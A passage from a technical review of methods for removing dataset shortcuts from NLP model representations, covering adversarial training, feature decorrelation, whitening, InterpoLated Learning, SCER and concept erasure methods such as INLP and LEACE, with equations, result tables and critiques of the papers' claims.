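The paper does not mention separate out-of-distribution data for choosing these values, and the main result uses the values with the highest HANS scores. This casts little doubt on the gain over ordinary fine-tuning, because every setting in the table beats 61.22% by at least 3.7 points. The results on SNLI and FEVER also support DCT, since Lyu and colleagues give a single set of values for all three datasets.

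### Limits and later work

DCT keeps an ordinary linear classification head, which may not make the best use of the new representation. Li and colleagues tested their contrastively trained BERT against attacks that replace words, predicting either from the nearest training examples alone or by averaging that prediction with the linear head's. Using the nearest examples alone did better in all four tests, by 4 to 25 points, and Li and colleagues concluded that a linear head can remain fragile even after contrastive training. These attacks differ from dataset shortcuts, but a similar comparison for DCT would help separate the effects of the encoder and the head.

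No independent replication or extension of DCT seems to be available, so all the figures for it come from the researchers who designed it. Others could fill several of the gaps without training a new model by using the released checkpoints to score the two halves of HANS separately and to probe for properties other than shortcuts.

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they implemented DCT only for classification. They name question answering and named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text) as the tasks to try next. DCT uses a small set of labels to decide which examples to pull together and which to push apart. In question answering, where the answer is a stretch of a passage, two examples rarely have the same answer, so DCT would need a different definition of a positive example.

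## Other ways to train shortcut features out of a representation

DCT changes a representation by choosing which examples should have similar vectors. Other methods train the encoder against a classifier that detects the shortcut, try to make the coordinates of the representation independent of one another, blend the vectors of different examples, or penalise the direction in which a shortcut shifts the vectors. Several of these methods raise BERT's HANS accuracy by 9 to 13 points. InterpoLated Learning has the largest gain, but a probe can detect the shortcuts almost as easily as it can after ordinary fine-tuning.

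### Training against an adversary

The hypothesis-only classifier that exposed the artefacts in SNLI can also serve as an opponent during training. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference*. Their model encodes the premise and hypothesis separately, as vectors $u$ and $v$, and predicts the label from both. An extra classifier, the adversary, tries to predict the label from $v$ alone, and the encoder learns to make it fail. If $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ are the parameters of the encoder, the main classifier $F$ and the adversary $A$, the objective is:

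$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\,\max_{\psi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(F_\phi(u,v),\,y\big)-\lambda\,\ell\big(A_\psi(v),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The adversary maximises this expression by making its own loss small. The encoder minimises it by making the main classifier's loss small and the adversary's loss large, with $\lambda$ setting the balance between the two. Gradient reversal performs both optimisations in a single training pass. A layer between the encoder and the adversary passes $v$ forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back. The adversary's gradient therefore trains the adversary to reduce its loss and the encoder to increase it.

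If the adversary were always the best possible classifier, its loss would equal the uncertainty about the label that remains given $v$. With three equally common labels, this uncertainty is at most $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, and reaches it only if $v$ contains no information about the label. But a real adversary is a small network trained alongside the encoder, and it can fail to predict the label even when $v$ still contains information about it.

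An adversary can fail to predict a shortcut feature that the encoder still stores. Suppose the encoder stores the presence of a negation word in two coordinates. Each is +1 or −1 at random, but their product is +1 if the hypothesis contains a negation and −1 if it doesn't. A linear adversary trained with cross-entropy learns nothing from them, because neither coordinate is related to negation by itself. A classifier with a hidden layer can combine the two and detect the negation perfectly. An adversary can also fail because the encoder changes faster than the adversary adapts. If it always chooses the wrong one of two labels, its loss is very high, but swapping its answers would make it always right. Checking whether the information is gone therefore requires probing the finished encoder.

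In *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020) found that sentence vectors trained against one adversary can still contain the bias. They used several adversaries at once, because an encoding that defeats one is less likely to defeat them all. This reduced the bias further, and larger sentence vectors benefited from more adversaries. However, a different kind of classifier might still recover the label from the vectors.

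If $v$ contained no information about the label, it could not reliably record any cue that predicts the label, such as "did not" in a FEVER claim. Removing all label information would therefore cause the loss of meaning that He, Zha and Wang warned about.

The method also fits BERT poorly. BERT usually encodes the premise and hypothesis together, so its representation has no separate part for the hypothesis. An adversary that received the joint vector would predict the same label from the same information as the main classifier, so training the encoder to make the adversary fail would make the classifier fail too.

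### Making the features independent

Dou, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Decorrelate Irrelevant, Purify Relevant*, start from a different diagnosis. They argue that a shortcut misleads a model because it depends statistically on features that are relevant to the label. Their method, DePro, tries to break the dependence between all the features in the representation, so it needs no list of shortcuts. It has four steps:

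1. DePro takes each coordinate $a$ of BERT's sentence vector and computes several random Fourier features from it. Each has the form $\sqrt{2}\cos(\omega a+\varphi)$, with $\omega$ and $\varphi$ drawn at random.
2. It gives each training example a weight and adjusts the weights to minimise the covariance between the Fourier features of different coordinates.
3. It trains BERT with cross-entropy, multiplying each example's loss by its weight.
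4. It "purifies" the sentence vector by increasing its mutual information with the words that most affect the loss.

The cosines are there because zero covariance doesn't guarantee independence. If $a$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and $b=a^2$, their covariance is zero even though $a$ determines $b$. The covariance between $\cos(a)$ and $b$ is not zero, so comparing cosines reveals the dependence. For coordinates $i$ and $j$, write $\tilde{\Sigma}_{ij;w}$ for the table of covariances between their Fourier features, calculated with example weights $w$. DePro then chooses:

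$$w^*=\arg\min_{w}\sum_{i<j}\big\lVert\tilde{\Sigma}_{ij;w}\big\rVert_F^2,\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{n}w_k=n$$

The squared norm is the sum of the squares of all the entries in a table. BERT's 768 coordinates form 294,528 pairs, but a training batch of 32 examples has only 32 weights, so decorrelation within a batch can only be approximate.

This objective adjusts the example weights, not the encoder. The features become less dependent on one another in the weighted data, but the encoder's loss has no term that penalises dependence. In this respect, DePro resembles example-level debiasing, except that its weights come from relations among features instead of a bias-only model.

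Kernel-Whitening, which Gao, Dou and colleagues (2022), in *Kernel-Whitening*, developed with some of the same researchers, also transforms the vectors that the classifier receives. Ordinary whitening subtracts the mean vector $\mu$ and rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two coordinates are correlated. If the covariance matrix of the vectors is $U\Lambda U^\top$, where $U$ contains the principal directions and $\Lambda$ their variances, then:

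$$\tilde{z}=\Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top(z-\mu)$$

To deal with nonlinear dependence as well, Gao and colleagues first describe each vector by its similarity to a set of reference vectors. They use the radial basis function, a similarity measure that falls towards zero as the distance between two vectors grows. The Nyström approximation turns these similarities into new coordinates. If $k_S(z)$ lists the similarities between $z$ and the reference vectors, and $G_S$ contains the references' similarities to one another, the new vector is:

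$$\phi(z)=k_S(z)\,G_S^{-1/2}$$

A batch of 32 provides too few references, so the method also keeps a running summary of earlier batches. It then learns example weights that reduce the remaining covariance, as DePro does, and trains the classifier on the transformed vectors.

The table shows results for BERT. The whitening results use 384 coordinates. The MNLI figures for DePro and for the two whitening methods come from different evaluation sets.

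| Method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric v1 | Symmetric v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.3 | 61.1 | 85.4 | 55.2 | 63.2 |
| DePro without decorrelation | 84.7 | 63.2 | 85.9 | 57.5 | 65.2 |
| DePro without purification | 82.6 | 68.7 | 83.6 | 64.3 | 67.9 |
| DePro | 83.2 | 70.3 | 84.5 | 65.2 | 69.2 |
| Linear whitening | 83.7 | 70.4 | 85.9 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| Kernel-Whitening | 83.9 | 70.9 | 87.8 | 66.2 | 70.3 |

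Decorrelation accounts for most of DePro's gain. By itself, it raises HANS accuracy by 7.6 points and lowers MNLI accuracy by 1.7, a trade-off similar to that of example-level methods. Purification adds about two points on HANS with or without decorrelation, and recovers some MNLI accuracy.

Kernel-Whitening's nonlinear step improves HANS accuracy by only 0.5 points over linear whitening, and by 0.2 in a version with 64 coordinates. Neither paper reports the spread of these scores. Other studies found that HANS accuracy varies by about a point between runs, so the kernel's benefit remains unproven.

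Kernel-Whitening did notably well on paraphrase data. When trained on Quora Question Pairs, the version with 64 coordinates scored 90.8%, compared with 91% for ordinary BERT. On PAWS, a challenge set of sentence pairs with high word overlap, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 32.4% on non-duplicates and fell from 96.9% to 91.2% on duplicates. The trade-off was worse with 384 coordinates, as accuracy reached 43.2% on non-duplicates but fell to 72.7% on duplicates.

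The way DePro's settings were chosen makes its scores less certain. Dou and colleagues set aside part of the training data for tuning, but they report a different best setting for each challenge set. For version 1 of FEVER-Symmetric, they used twice as many Fourier features as original coordinates and the top 70% of words for purification, while for version 2 they used four times as many features and the top 60% of words. Both versions test models trained on the same FEVER data, so the two scores appear to come from differently tuned models.

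### Whether independent features are unbiased

Decorrelation methods assume that a shortcut stops misleading the model once it is independent of the other features. Suppose a task has two equally common labels, and a representation contains one task feature and one shortcut. The task feature points to the correct label on 95% of examples and the shortcut on 80%, and their errors are unrelated. The two features then agree on 77% of examples. Making them independent requires giving more weight to the other 23%, until those examples carry half the total weight.

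| Feature | Accuracy before weighting | Accuracy after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Task feature | 95% | 91% |
| Shortcut | 80% | 58% |

The shortcut loses most of its predictive value, which may help explain why the method works. But it still predicts the label better than chance, even though it is fully independent of the task feature. The outcome also depends on which feature is more accurate. If the shortcut were correct on 95% of examples and the task feature on 80%, decorrelation would favour the shortcut, with weighted accuracies of 91% for the shortcut and 58% for the task feature.

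A further limit is that the covariance objective does not use the labels. It therefore gives no reason to weight two examples differently if they have the same vector $z$ but different labels. A weight $w(z)$ that depends only on the vector cancels out of the label probabilities:

$$p_w(y\mid z)=\frac{w(z)\,p(z,y)}{\sum_{y'}w(z)\,p(z,y')}=p(y\mid z)$$

In the example, the task feature is correct in 19 of every 23 disagreements, and changing the weight given to all disagreements doesn't change that proportion. A classifier that fitted the data perfectly would therefore learn the same rule with or without the weights. Reweighting with a bias-only model avoids this problem because its weights depend on the label, so it can remove the association between overlap and entailment in MNLI.

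Whitening has a similar limit. When it keeps every coordinate, it is reversible, so it removes no information, and a linear classification head can compute the same functions from the whitened vectors as from the originals. Reducing 768 coordinates to 64 does discard information, but HANS accuracy was slightly higher with 384 coordinates than with 64, so losing information probably isn't what helps.

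Gao and colleagues give a derivation that appears to promise more. In the notation used for task features $x^t$ and shortcut features $x^b$, it concludes that once the two are independent:

$$p(y\mid x^t,x^b)=p(y\mid x^t)$$

The equation does not follow from independence alone. It also requires that the shortcut add no information about the label once the task features are given. If that is true, the equation already holds for the original, correlated data, so whitening has nothing to correct.

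The gains on HANS are still large, probably because of how training proceeds. Fine-tuning stops long before the model has learned everything it could from the data. DePro's weights make the model learn more from examples with unusual combinations of features, which may include the overlapping pairs that are not entailed. Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so a shortcut that dominates the original vectors no longer has an advantage early in training. Both papers show that the covariance between coordinates falls, but neither probes for overlap or negation, so their experiments do not show that the shortcuts became harder to detect.

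### Blending common and rare examples

InterpoLated Learning, or InterpoLL, dilutes the shortcut in the vectors that the classification head receives during training. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, first train TinyBERT on the task. They call the examples it classifies correctly the majority and those it gets wrong the minority, expecting that shortcuts work for the majority and fail for the minority. Whenever a majority example $x_i$ appears in a training batch, they pick a random minority example $x_j$ with the same label and blend the two vectors:

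$$z_i=(1-\lambda)f_{\text{enc}}(x_i)+\lambda f_{\text{enc}}(x_j),\qquad \lambda\sim\text{Uniform}(0,\,0.5)$$

The model then predicts their shared label from $z_i$. Minority examples keep their own vectors, and at test time the model does no blending.

Suppose an overlap coordinate is +1 for entailed pairs with complete word overlap and −1 for entailed pairs without it, and an entailment coordinate is +1 for every entailed pair. Blending reduces a majority example's overlap coordinate from 1 to $1-2\lambda$, which averages 0.5, and leaves its entailment coordinate at 1, so the head does better to rely on the entailment coordinate. Because $\lambda$ stays below 0.5, the majority example always contributes more than half of the blend. Letting $\lambda$ range up to 1 lowered accuracy.

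InterpoLL has the highest HANS score of the methods in this section. It raised HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 75.6%, while MNLI accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.6%. On FEVER, accuracy rose from 55.9% to 68.7% on the challenge data and fell by 0.6 points on the development data. The method also helped larger models, raising T5-3B's HANS accuracy from 78.9% to 84.5% (T5-3B has about 3 billion parameters). Training on MNLI took five hours, compared with four for ordinary fine-tuning.

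Part of the gain comes from blending in general. Mixup, an older technique that blends random pairs of examples and their labels, reached 69.3% on HANS, about half the improvement. The rest seems to come from choosing which examples to blend. How the minority examples are found matters little, since auxiliary models of different sizes all led to HANS scores between 74.8% and 75.6%. Korakakis and colleagues report that TinyBERT found 95.1% of the known minority examples in MNLI. This figure is recall, so it doesn't measure how many ordinary difficult examples TinyBERT also put in the minority.

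A planted shortcut is a more direct test of what the model uses. Korakakis and colleagues added a label to the start of each MNLI hypothesis. In training, it was the correct label with probability $p$ and a random one otherwise, and in testing it was always random. InterpoLL clearly reduced the model's reliance on the label when it was a strong cue. At $p=0.8$, InterpoLL scored 72.9% and ordinary fine-tuning 55.9%. At $p=0.2$, they scored almost the same, 80.3% and 80.1%.

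The probes give a different picture of the representation. Each cell shows compression, followed by probe accuracy.

| Shortcut in MNLI | Ordinary fine-tuning | InterpoLL |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 2.9 ± 0.3 / 86.9% | 2.7 ± 0.3 / 86.7% |
| Subsequence | 2.5 ± 0.3 / 87.8% | 2.5 ± 0.3 / 87.6% |
| Negation words | 2.7 ± 0.3 / 95.1% | 2.5 ± 0.2 / 94.8% |

Korakakis and colleagues conclude that InterpoLL reduces the presence of shortcut features, but the differences are all within the variation between runs, and probe accuracy falls by no more than 0.3 points. The data support only the weaker conclusion that InterpoLL avoids the increase in extractability that accompanies many example-level methods. Product of experts, for example, had a compression of 3.9 for overlap in the same experiment. The lack of a clear reduction fits InterpoLL's design, which has no term that penalises the encoder for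 representing a shortcut. Its 13-point gain on HANS is evidence that a model can become much more robust while its shortcuts remain almost as easy to detect.

Two of the paper's results may be unreliable. Product of experts and another comparison method have identical probe results for every shortcut, including the spreads, which suggests a copying error. In a test of robustness to noise, giving wrong labels to 5% of the training data cut BERT's MNLI accuracy from 84.9% to 41.8%. That drop is implausibly large when 95% of the examples are unaffected, so InterpoLL's score of 64.8% in the same test is weak evidence about its tolerance of noise.

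### Masking shortcut words

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, try to make predictions depend less on shortcut words. Their method, divergence-based regularisation, masks tokens (words or parts of words) that act as shortcuts, and trains the model to give similar predictions for the original text $x$ and the masked text $\tilde{x}$. In outline, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,D\big(p(\cdot\mid x),\,p(\cdot\mid\tilde{x})\big)$$

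Here $D$ measures the difference between the two distributions over labels.

The added term acts on the model's output, so the encoder can keep representing a shortcut as long as masking it does not change the prediction. The larger problem is that a shortcut word may also matter to the correct label, as "not" does in the claim about Magic Johnson. With "not" masked, the evidence could support or refute the claim. Training the model to keep its prediction anyway would make it less sensitive to the negation.

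DePro's purification step has the opposite risk, because it can strengthen the link between a shortcut word and the sentence vector. The step discards the 30% to 40% of words that least affect the loss, such as punctuation and common function words, and strengthens the sentence vector's link to the remaining words. If the model relies on a shortcut word, that word affects the loss, so DePro would normally keep it. A word's effect on the loss shows how much the current model responds to it, but whether that response is justified depends on the task and on how annotators created the data.

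### Penalising a shortcut's direction

If the training data include the value of the shortcut for each example, one can measure how the shortcut shifts the representation. The SCER method in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) divides the examples into groups by label $y$ and by a second property $d$, called the domain, which could be the presence of a negation word. It then computes the mean vector $\mu^{(y,d)}$ of each group.

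Comparing neutral hypotheses with and without negation shows what negation changes in the vector when the label stays the same. Comparing neutral and contradictory hypotheses that all contain negation shows what the label changes when negation stays the same. For two domains $d$ and $d'$ and two labels $y$ and $y'$, SCER averages such differences into a spurious direction and a core direction:

$$\Delta_{\text{spur}}=\operatorname{avg}\big|\mu^{(y,d)}-\mu^{(y,d')}\big|,\qquad \Delta_{\text{core}}=\operatorname{avg}\big|\mu^{(y,d)}-\mu^{(y',d)}\big|$$

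It then measures how closely the head's weights follow each direction. If $\beta_j$ is the weight vector for label $j$, $m$ is the number of labels and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the representations, the spurious loss simplifies to:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spur}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\langle\beta_j,\Delta_{\text{spur}}\rangle}{\sqrt{\beta_j^\top\Sigma\,\beta_j}}$$

The core loss has the same form but uses $\Delta_{\text{core}}$. The total loss adds $\lambda_{\text{spur}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{spur}}$ and subtracts $\lambda_{\text{core}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{core}}$, so training should make the model rely less on the shortcut and more on differences between labels. The model can lower the spurious loss by moving the group means closer together or by turning the head's weights away from the spurious direction. Only the first removes shortcut information from the representation.

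The equations as printed do not fully capture this idea. Taking the absolute value of each coordinate discards the signs that define a direction. If the shortcut shifts the vectors by (1, −1), the formula gives (1, 1), which is perpendicular to the real shift. Averaging over labels can also hide reliance on the shortcut. In a two-label classifier with weights $\beta$ and $-\beta$, the two terms cancel and the spurious loss is zero, however strongly $\beta$ aligns with the shortcut direction.

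SCER adds these terms to GroupDRO, an example-level method that gives the most weight to the groups with the highest loss. On language data, most of the benefit comes from GroupDRO. Worst-group accuracy on MNLI was 66.8% with ordinary training, 76.0 ± 0.7% with GroupDRO and 76.8 ± 0.5% with SCER. The 0.8-point difference between SCER and GroupDRO is about as large as the spreads.

The penalty seems to matter more when some group has no training examples, because GroupDRO then has no examples from that group to reweight. Park and colleagues tested this on ColorMNIST, handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label. With one combination of label and colour missing from training, worst-group accuracy was 44.1% for GroupDRO and 59.6% for SCER. This is good evidence for acting on features, but colour is simpler and easier to separate from the task than negation or word overlap.

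SCER's main practical weakness is that it needs group labels. Park and colleagues also tested it on ColorMNIST with groups inferred by another algorithm, which matched the true groups more than 95% of the time. SCER's average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 68.2% for a similar combination with GroupDRO. The spreads were 5.5 and 7.0 points, respectively, so SCER's advantage in this test is uncertain.

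### A method that purifies the bias-only model

Du, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Natural Language Understanding via Information Entropy Guided Debiasing*, also purify features, but in the bias-only models. They train 40 copies of BERT on random samples of 2,000 examples each, which gives 40 values for each coordinate of a training example's sentence vector. If the values form two clear peaks, the method keeps the peak with the higher entropy, assuming that it reflects shortcuts and the other reflects meaning. A small network predicts the label from the averages of the retained values, and its predictions debias the main model through product of experts.

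The method is a form of example-level debiasing because nothing constrains what the main model represents. It raised HANS accuracy from 61.5% to 72.4% and lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 82.8%. Without purification, HANS accuracy was 68.7%, and keeping the lower-entropy peak instead reduced it to 62.9%. The ablation supports the choice of peak, but the explanation is doubtful because the entropy measures how widely the values for one example vary across the 40 models, not how much information they contain about a shortcut.

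### What each method must know in advance

DePro and Kernel-Whitening require the least knowledge of specific shortcuts but rely on a strong assumption about how shortcuts cause harm. SCER requires the most information, because it needs a shortcut value for every training example. InterpoLL, like DCT, relies on a weak model's errors.

| Method | What it must know or assume about the shortcut |
|---|---|
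| Adversarial removal | The shortcut is detectable in a known part of the input, such as the hypothesis |
| DePro and Kernel-Whitening | The shortcut does harm through its dependence on other features |
| InterpoLL | A weak model makes most of its errors where the shortcut misleads |
| DBR | The shortcut lies in particular words that can be identified and masked |
| SCER | The shortcut's value for every training example, or a reliable way to infer it |
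| Entropy-guided debiasing | Models trained on small samples mostly encode shortcuts |

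## Erasing shortcut directions from a trained representation

Concept erasure is the most literal form of feature-level debiasing. It edits a trained encoder's vectors so that a given class of probe cannot predict a property from them. Each example used to fit the edit needs a label for the property, such as whether the hypothesis contains a negation word, but the encoder needs no retraining. For linear probes, the removal can be provably complete. The main difficulty is that a shortcut, by definition, correlates with the task label, so removing everything that helps a linear probe predict the shortcut can also remove information the classifier needs for the task.

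### Deleting one probe's direction after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). A linear probe for a two-valued property scores a vector $x$ by its dot product with a weight vector $w$. If $w$ has length 1, subtracting the part of $x$ that lies along it makes the score zero for every example:

$$x' = x - (w\cdot x)\,w$$

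One subtraction is rarely enough, because a new probe can usually find another direction that predicts the property. INLP therefore repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Project all the vectors onto the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors to which it gives a score of zero.
3. Train a new probe on the projected vectors, and continue until no probe beats guessing the most common value.

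To debias a classifier, one inserts the combined projection between the encoder and the classification head, then refits the head.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether INLP could remove gender information from GloVe vectors, each of which represents a single word. A linear probe separated male-associated from female-associated words with 100% accuracy before the edit and 49.3% after 35 rounds. Removing directions learned from data worked better than removing directions chosen by people. A linear probe scored 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP, compared with 80.7% after removing ten hand-chosen directions, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she".

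Another experiment used BERT vectors to predict people's professions from short biographies. Applying 300 rounds of INLP reduced accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%. It also reduced the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession, from 0.184 to 0.095. That many rounds can delete over a third of BERT's 768 dimensions to hide one binary property.

### When no linear probe can beat a constant

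INLP stops when training fails to produce a useful probe. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found an exact condition that makes the search unnecessary. Let $X$ be the representation and $Z$ the property. No linear predictor of $Z$ can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant prediction, for any convex loss, if and only if every value of $Z$ has the same mean vector:

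$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=j]=\mathbb{E}[X]\ \text{ for every } j \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Cov}(X,Z)=0$$

The proof that equal means are sufficient takes one line. For a convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's mean (Jensen's inequality), so a predictor with weights $A$ and constant $b$ satisfies:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(AX+b,\,Z)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A\,\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z]+b,\,Z)\big]\;=\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A\,\mathbb{E}[X]+b,\,Z)\big]$$

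The last expression is the loss of a constant prediction. Conversely, if the means differ, the gradient of the cross-entropy at the best constant prediction is not zero, so a small change in the weights lowers the loss.

The guarantee concerns loss, so a linear rule can still do well by other measures. Suppose a feature equals 1 for 80% of one group and −4 for the rest, while it equals −1 for 80% of the other group and 4 for the rest. Both means are zero, so logistic regression learns nothing, yet the feature's sign identifies the group 80% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUROC, a measure of how well a score ranks pairs of examples.

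### The closed-form edit

A linear edit that multiplies $x$ by a matrix $P$ and adds a constant satisfies the condition exactly when $P\,\Sigma_{XZ}=0$, where $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the covariance between the representation and the property. Many matrices do this, including one that deletes everything. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) chooses the edit with the smallest average squared change to the vectors:

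$$r(x)=x-W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,\big(x-\mathbb{E}[X]\big)$$

Here $W=(\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}$ is the whitening matrix, which gives the data equal variance in every direction, and $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening. The matrix $\Pi$ projects onto the whitened directions that covary with $Z$. LEACE centres and whitens a vector, isolates the part that covaries with $Z$, converts that part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it from the original vector.

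LEACE removes one direction for a two-valued property. In one of Belrose and colleagues' experiments, it removed 17 dimensions for 18 part-of-speech tags, whereas 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left the tags detectable. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues had already found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) that projecting out a single direction, the difference between the two group means, hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other relations among words less.

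### Oblique, not orthogonal

LEACE is in general an oblique projection, as Belrose and colleagues show in their LEACE paper. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) also call it oblique in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, and *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) notes that the map is not in general a symmetric Euclidean projection. Ravuru and Srivastava, however, describe it as a "closed-form orthogonal projection". The confusion is understandable because LEACE uses an orthogonal projection, $\Pi$, but applies it to the whitened data.

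An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point in a fixed subspace, which sounds like the smallest possible edit. But the erasure condition restricts only which directions the edit deletes, not where the points end up. LEACE uses this freedom to rebuild part of what it deletes from whatever is correlated with it. Belrose and colleagues illustrate this with four points, where the second coordinate is the sum of the first coordinate and $Z$:

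| Original point | $Z$ | After the orthogonal edit | After the oblique edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Both edits make $Z$ impossible to predict, because each remaining position has one point for each value of $Z$. The orthogonal edit sets the second coordinate to zero, which produces an average squared change of 2. The oblique edit replaces the second coordinate with its best prediction from the first, which produces an average squared change of 1.

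LEACE replaces each coordinate with the closest linear function of $x$ that is uncorrelated with $Z$. Because it does this separately for each coordinate, the same edit is optimal under every norm that comes from an inner product. However, its oblique projection can lengthen vectors. When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of a language model, the vectors sometimes grew without limit, so the researchers had to blend in some of the orthogonal projection to keep them stable.

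### What a perfect erasure costs

Erasing even one direction can remove task information. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, each with independent noise of variance 1. The means of two equally common task classes differ by (1, 1), and a shortcut unrelated to the label shifts only the first coordinate. Ignoring the shortcut's shift, the class means are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, and the best linear classifier has accuracy $\Phi(\sqrt{2}/2)$, or about 76%, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Erasing the first coordinate reduces the distance to 1 and the accuracy to $\Phi(0.5)$, or about 69%.

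LEACE's oblique edit does not recover the lost seven points. It would fill the first coordinate with 0.2 times the second, which gives a classifier no new information. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if two projections delete the same directions, a linear classifier refitted without regularisation makes identical predictions after either one.

A correlation between the shortcut and the label makes the damage worse. Suppose the shortcut occurs in 80% of one class and 20% of the other, and shifts the first coordinate by 2. The examples with the shortcut then differ on average from those without it by:

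$$(2,\,0)+0.6\times(1,\,1)=(2.6,\,0.6)$$

The second term comes from the task, because the shortcut is more common in one class. Equalising the means requires deleting this slanted direction, which leaves only the direction perpendicular to it. Along that direction, the task classes are 0.75 apart and the shortcut shifts examples by 0.45 the opposite way. The best classifier now gets about 59% of examples from the same data right. The edit has overcorrected, since accuracy is 56% where the shortcut agrees with the label and 73% where it disagrees.

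In the extreme case, the representation contains no information about the shortcut. The first term is then zero, the difference between the means is 0.6 × (1, 1), and a perfect erasure deletes the entire task signal.

### Collateral damage in practice

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) criticize erasure methods that rely on probes. They prove that a probe can give weight to task features even when the shortcut's own features predict the shortcut perfectly. This happens because many probes maximize the margin between groups, and correlated features can widen that margin.

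Erasing a shortcut direction can make a classifier depend on the shortcut, as an example with four points shows. The first coordinate is a shortcut feature and the second is a task feature. The points (1, 1) and (3, −1) have the shortcut, and (−1, −1) and (−3, 1) lack it. A probe that uses only the first coordinate and a probe that weights both equally each classify all four points correctly, with margins of 1 and 1.41 respectively. INLP would delete the second probe's direction, after which each point's second coordinate would be half the difference between its original task and shortcut features. A classifier that had used only the task feature would then depend on the shortcut.

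To test this on MNLI, Kumar and colleagues simplified the task to detecting contradiction, and treated the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" as the concept to remove. They started with a "clean" RoBERTa classifier, trained on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so negation could not help it predict the label. A good removal method should not change such a classifier, but INLP eventually reduced its accuracy to random guessing at every nonzero level of correlation between negation and contradiction.

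Complete collapse partly reflects running INLP for too many rounds with a frozen head. But stopping early can leave a classifier relying on a shortcut it had previously ignored. In an experiment on synthetic data where the shortcut was sentence length, the task and length labels agreed on 80% of examples, and the researchers stopped INLP when task accuracy first fell. Changing the length then shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, even though the original classifier had ignored length.

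Ravfogel and colleagues' own results show a similar loss without a frozen head. They predicted the sentiment of tweets while removing information about the writer's race, and varied the correlation between race and sentiment. With no correlation, INLP lowered accuracy only from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the positive tweets came from one group, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. Some of the 84% came from the shortcut, but 67% is well below the 76% that the classifier reached when race and sentiment were uncorrelated.

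Kumar and colleagues propose two checks. One is to run the removal method on a clean classifier and see whether it begins to use the shortcut. The other is a spuriousness score, which compares a classifier $f$ with a clean one on the examples where the shortcut misleads:

$$\psi(f)=\left|\,1-\frac{\text{accuracy of } f}{\text{accuracy of a clean classifier}}\,\right|$$

### How defenders answer the objection

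Belrose and colleagues attribute much of the damage to INLP's many unnecessary deletions. They erased part-of-speech information at every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, keeping the rest of the network fixed. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, which makes a smaller edit, and to 3.24 with an orthogonal method that ignores correlations among coordinates. Erasing random directions left the loss at 0.69.

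LEACE addresses the complaint about excess deletions but not the one about correlation. It trains no probe, but the covariance it uses combines the shortcut's effect with the task's, as in the two-coordinate example. The problem could be severe on MNLI, where a few shortcuts may span most of what separates the three labels. This may be part of why LEACE lowered BERT's MNLI accuracy by about 15 points in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments.

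Holstege and colleagues propose SPLICE, which deletes the same directions as LEACE but preserves the covariance between the representation and the task label. They report that it does less damage than LEACE on biographies and on a test of gender stereotypes. But they also prove that this advantage disappears if the head is refitted without regularisation. In the uncorrelated two-coordinate example, SPLICE would keep the class means 1.41 apart but stretch the noise by the same factor, so accuracy would stay at 69%. The method also requires the task and the shortcut to covary with different directions, so it doesn't apply in the extreme case where the encoder ignores the shortcut.

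Erasing the shortcut within each task class is more promising. In the correlated example, examples of the same class with and without the shortcut differ by exactly (2, 0). Deleting that direction leaves 69% accuracy instead of 59%, and if the encoder ignores the shortcut, nothing is deleted. *Null It Out* already does something similar by training each round's probe on a single, randomly chosen profession, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* treats erasure within each class as a separate requirement from erasure over the whole dataset.

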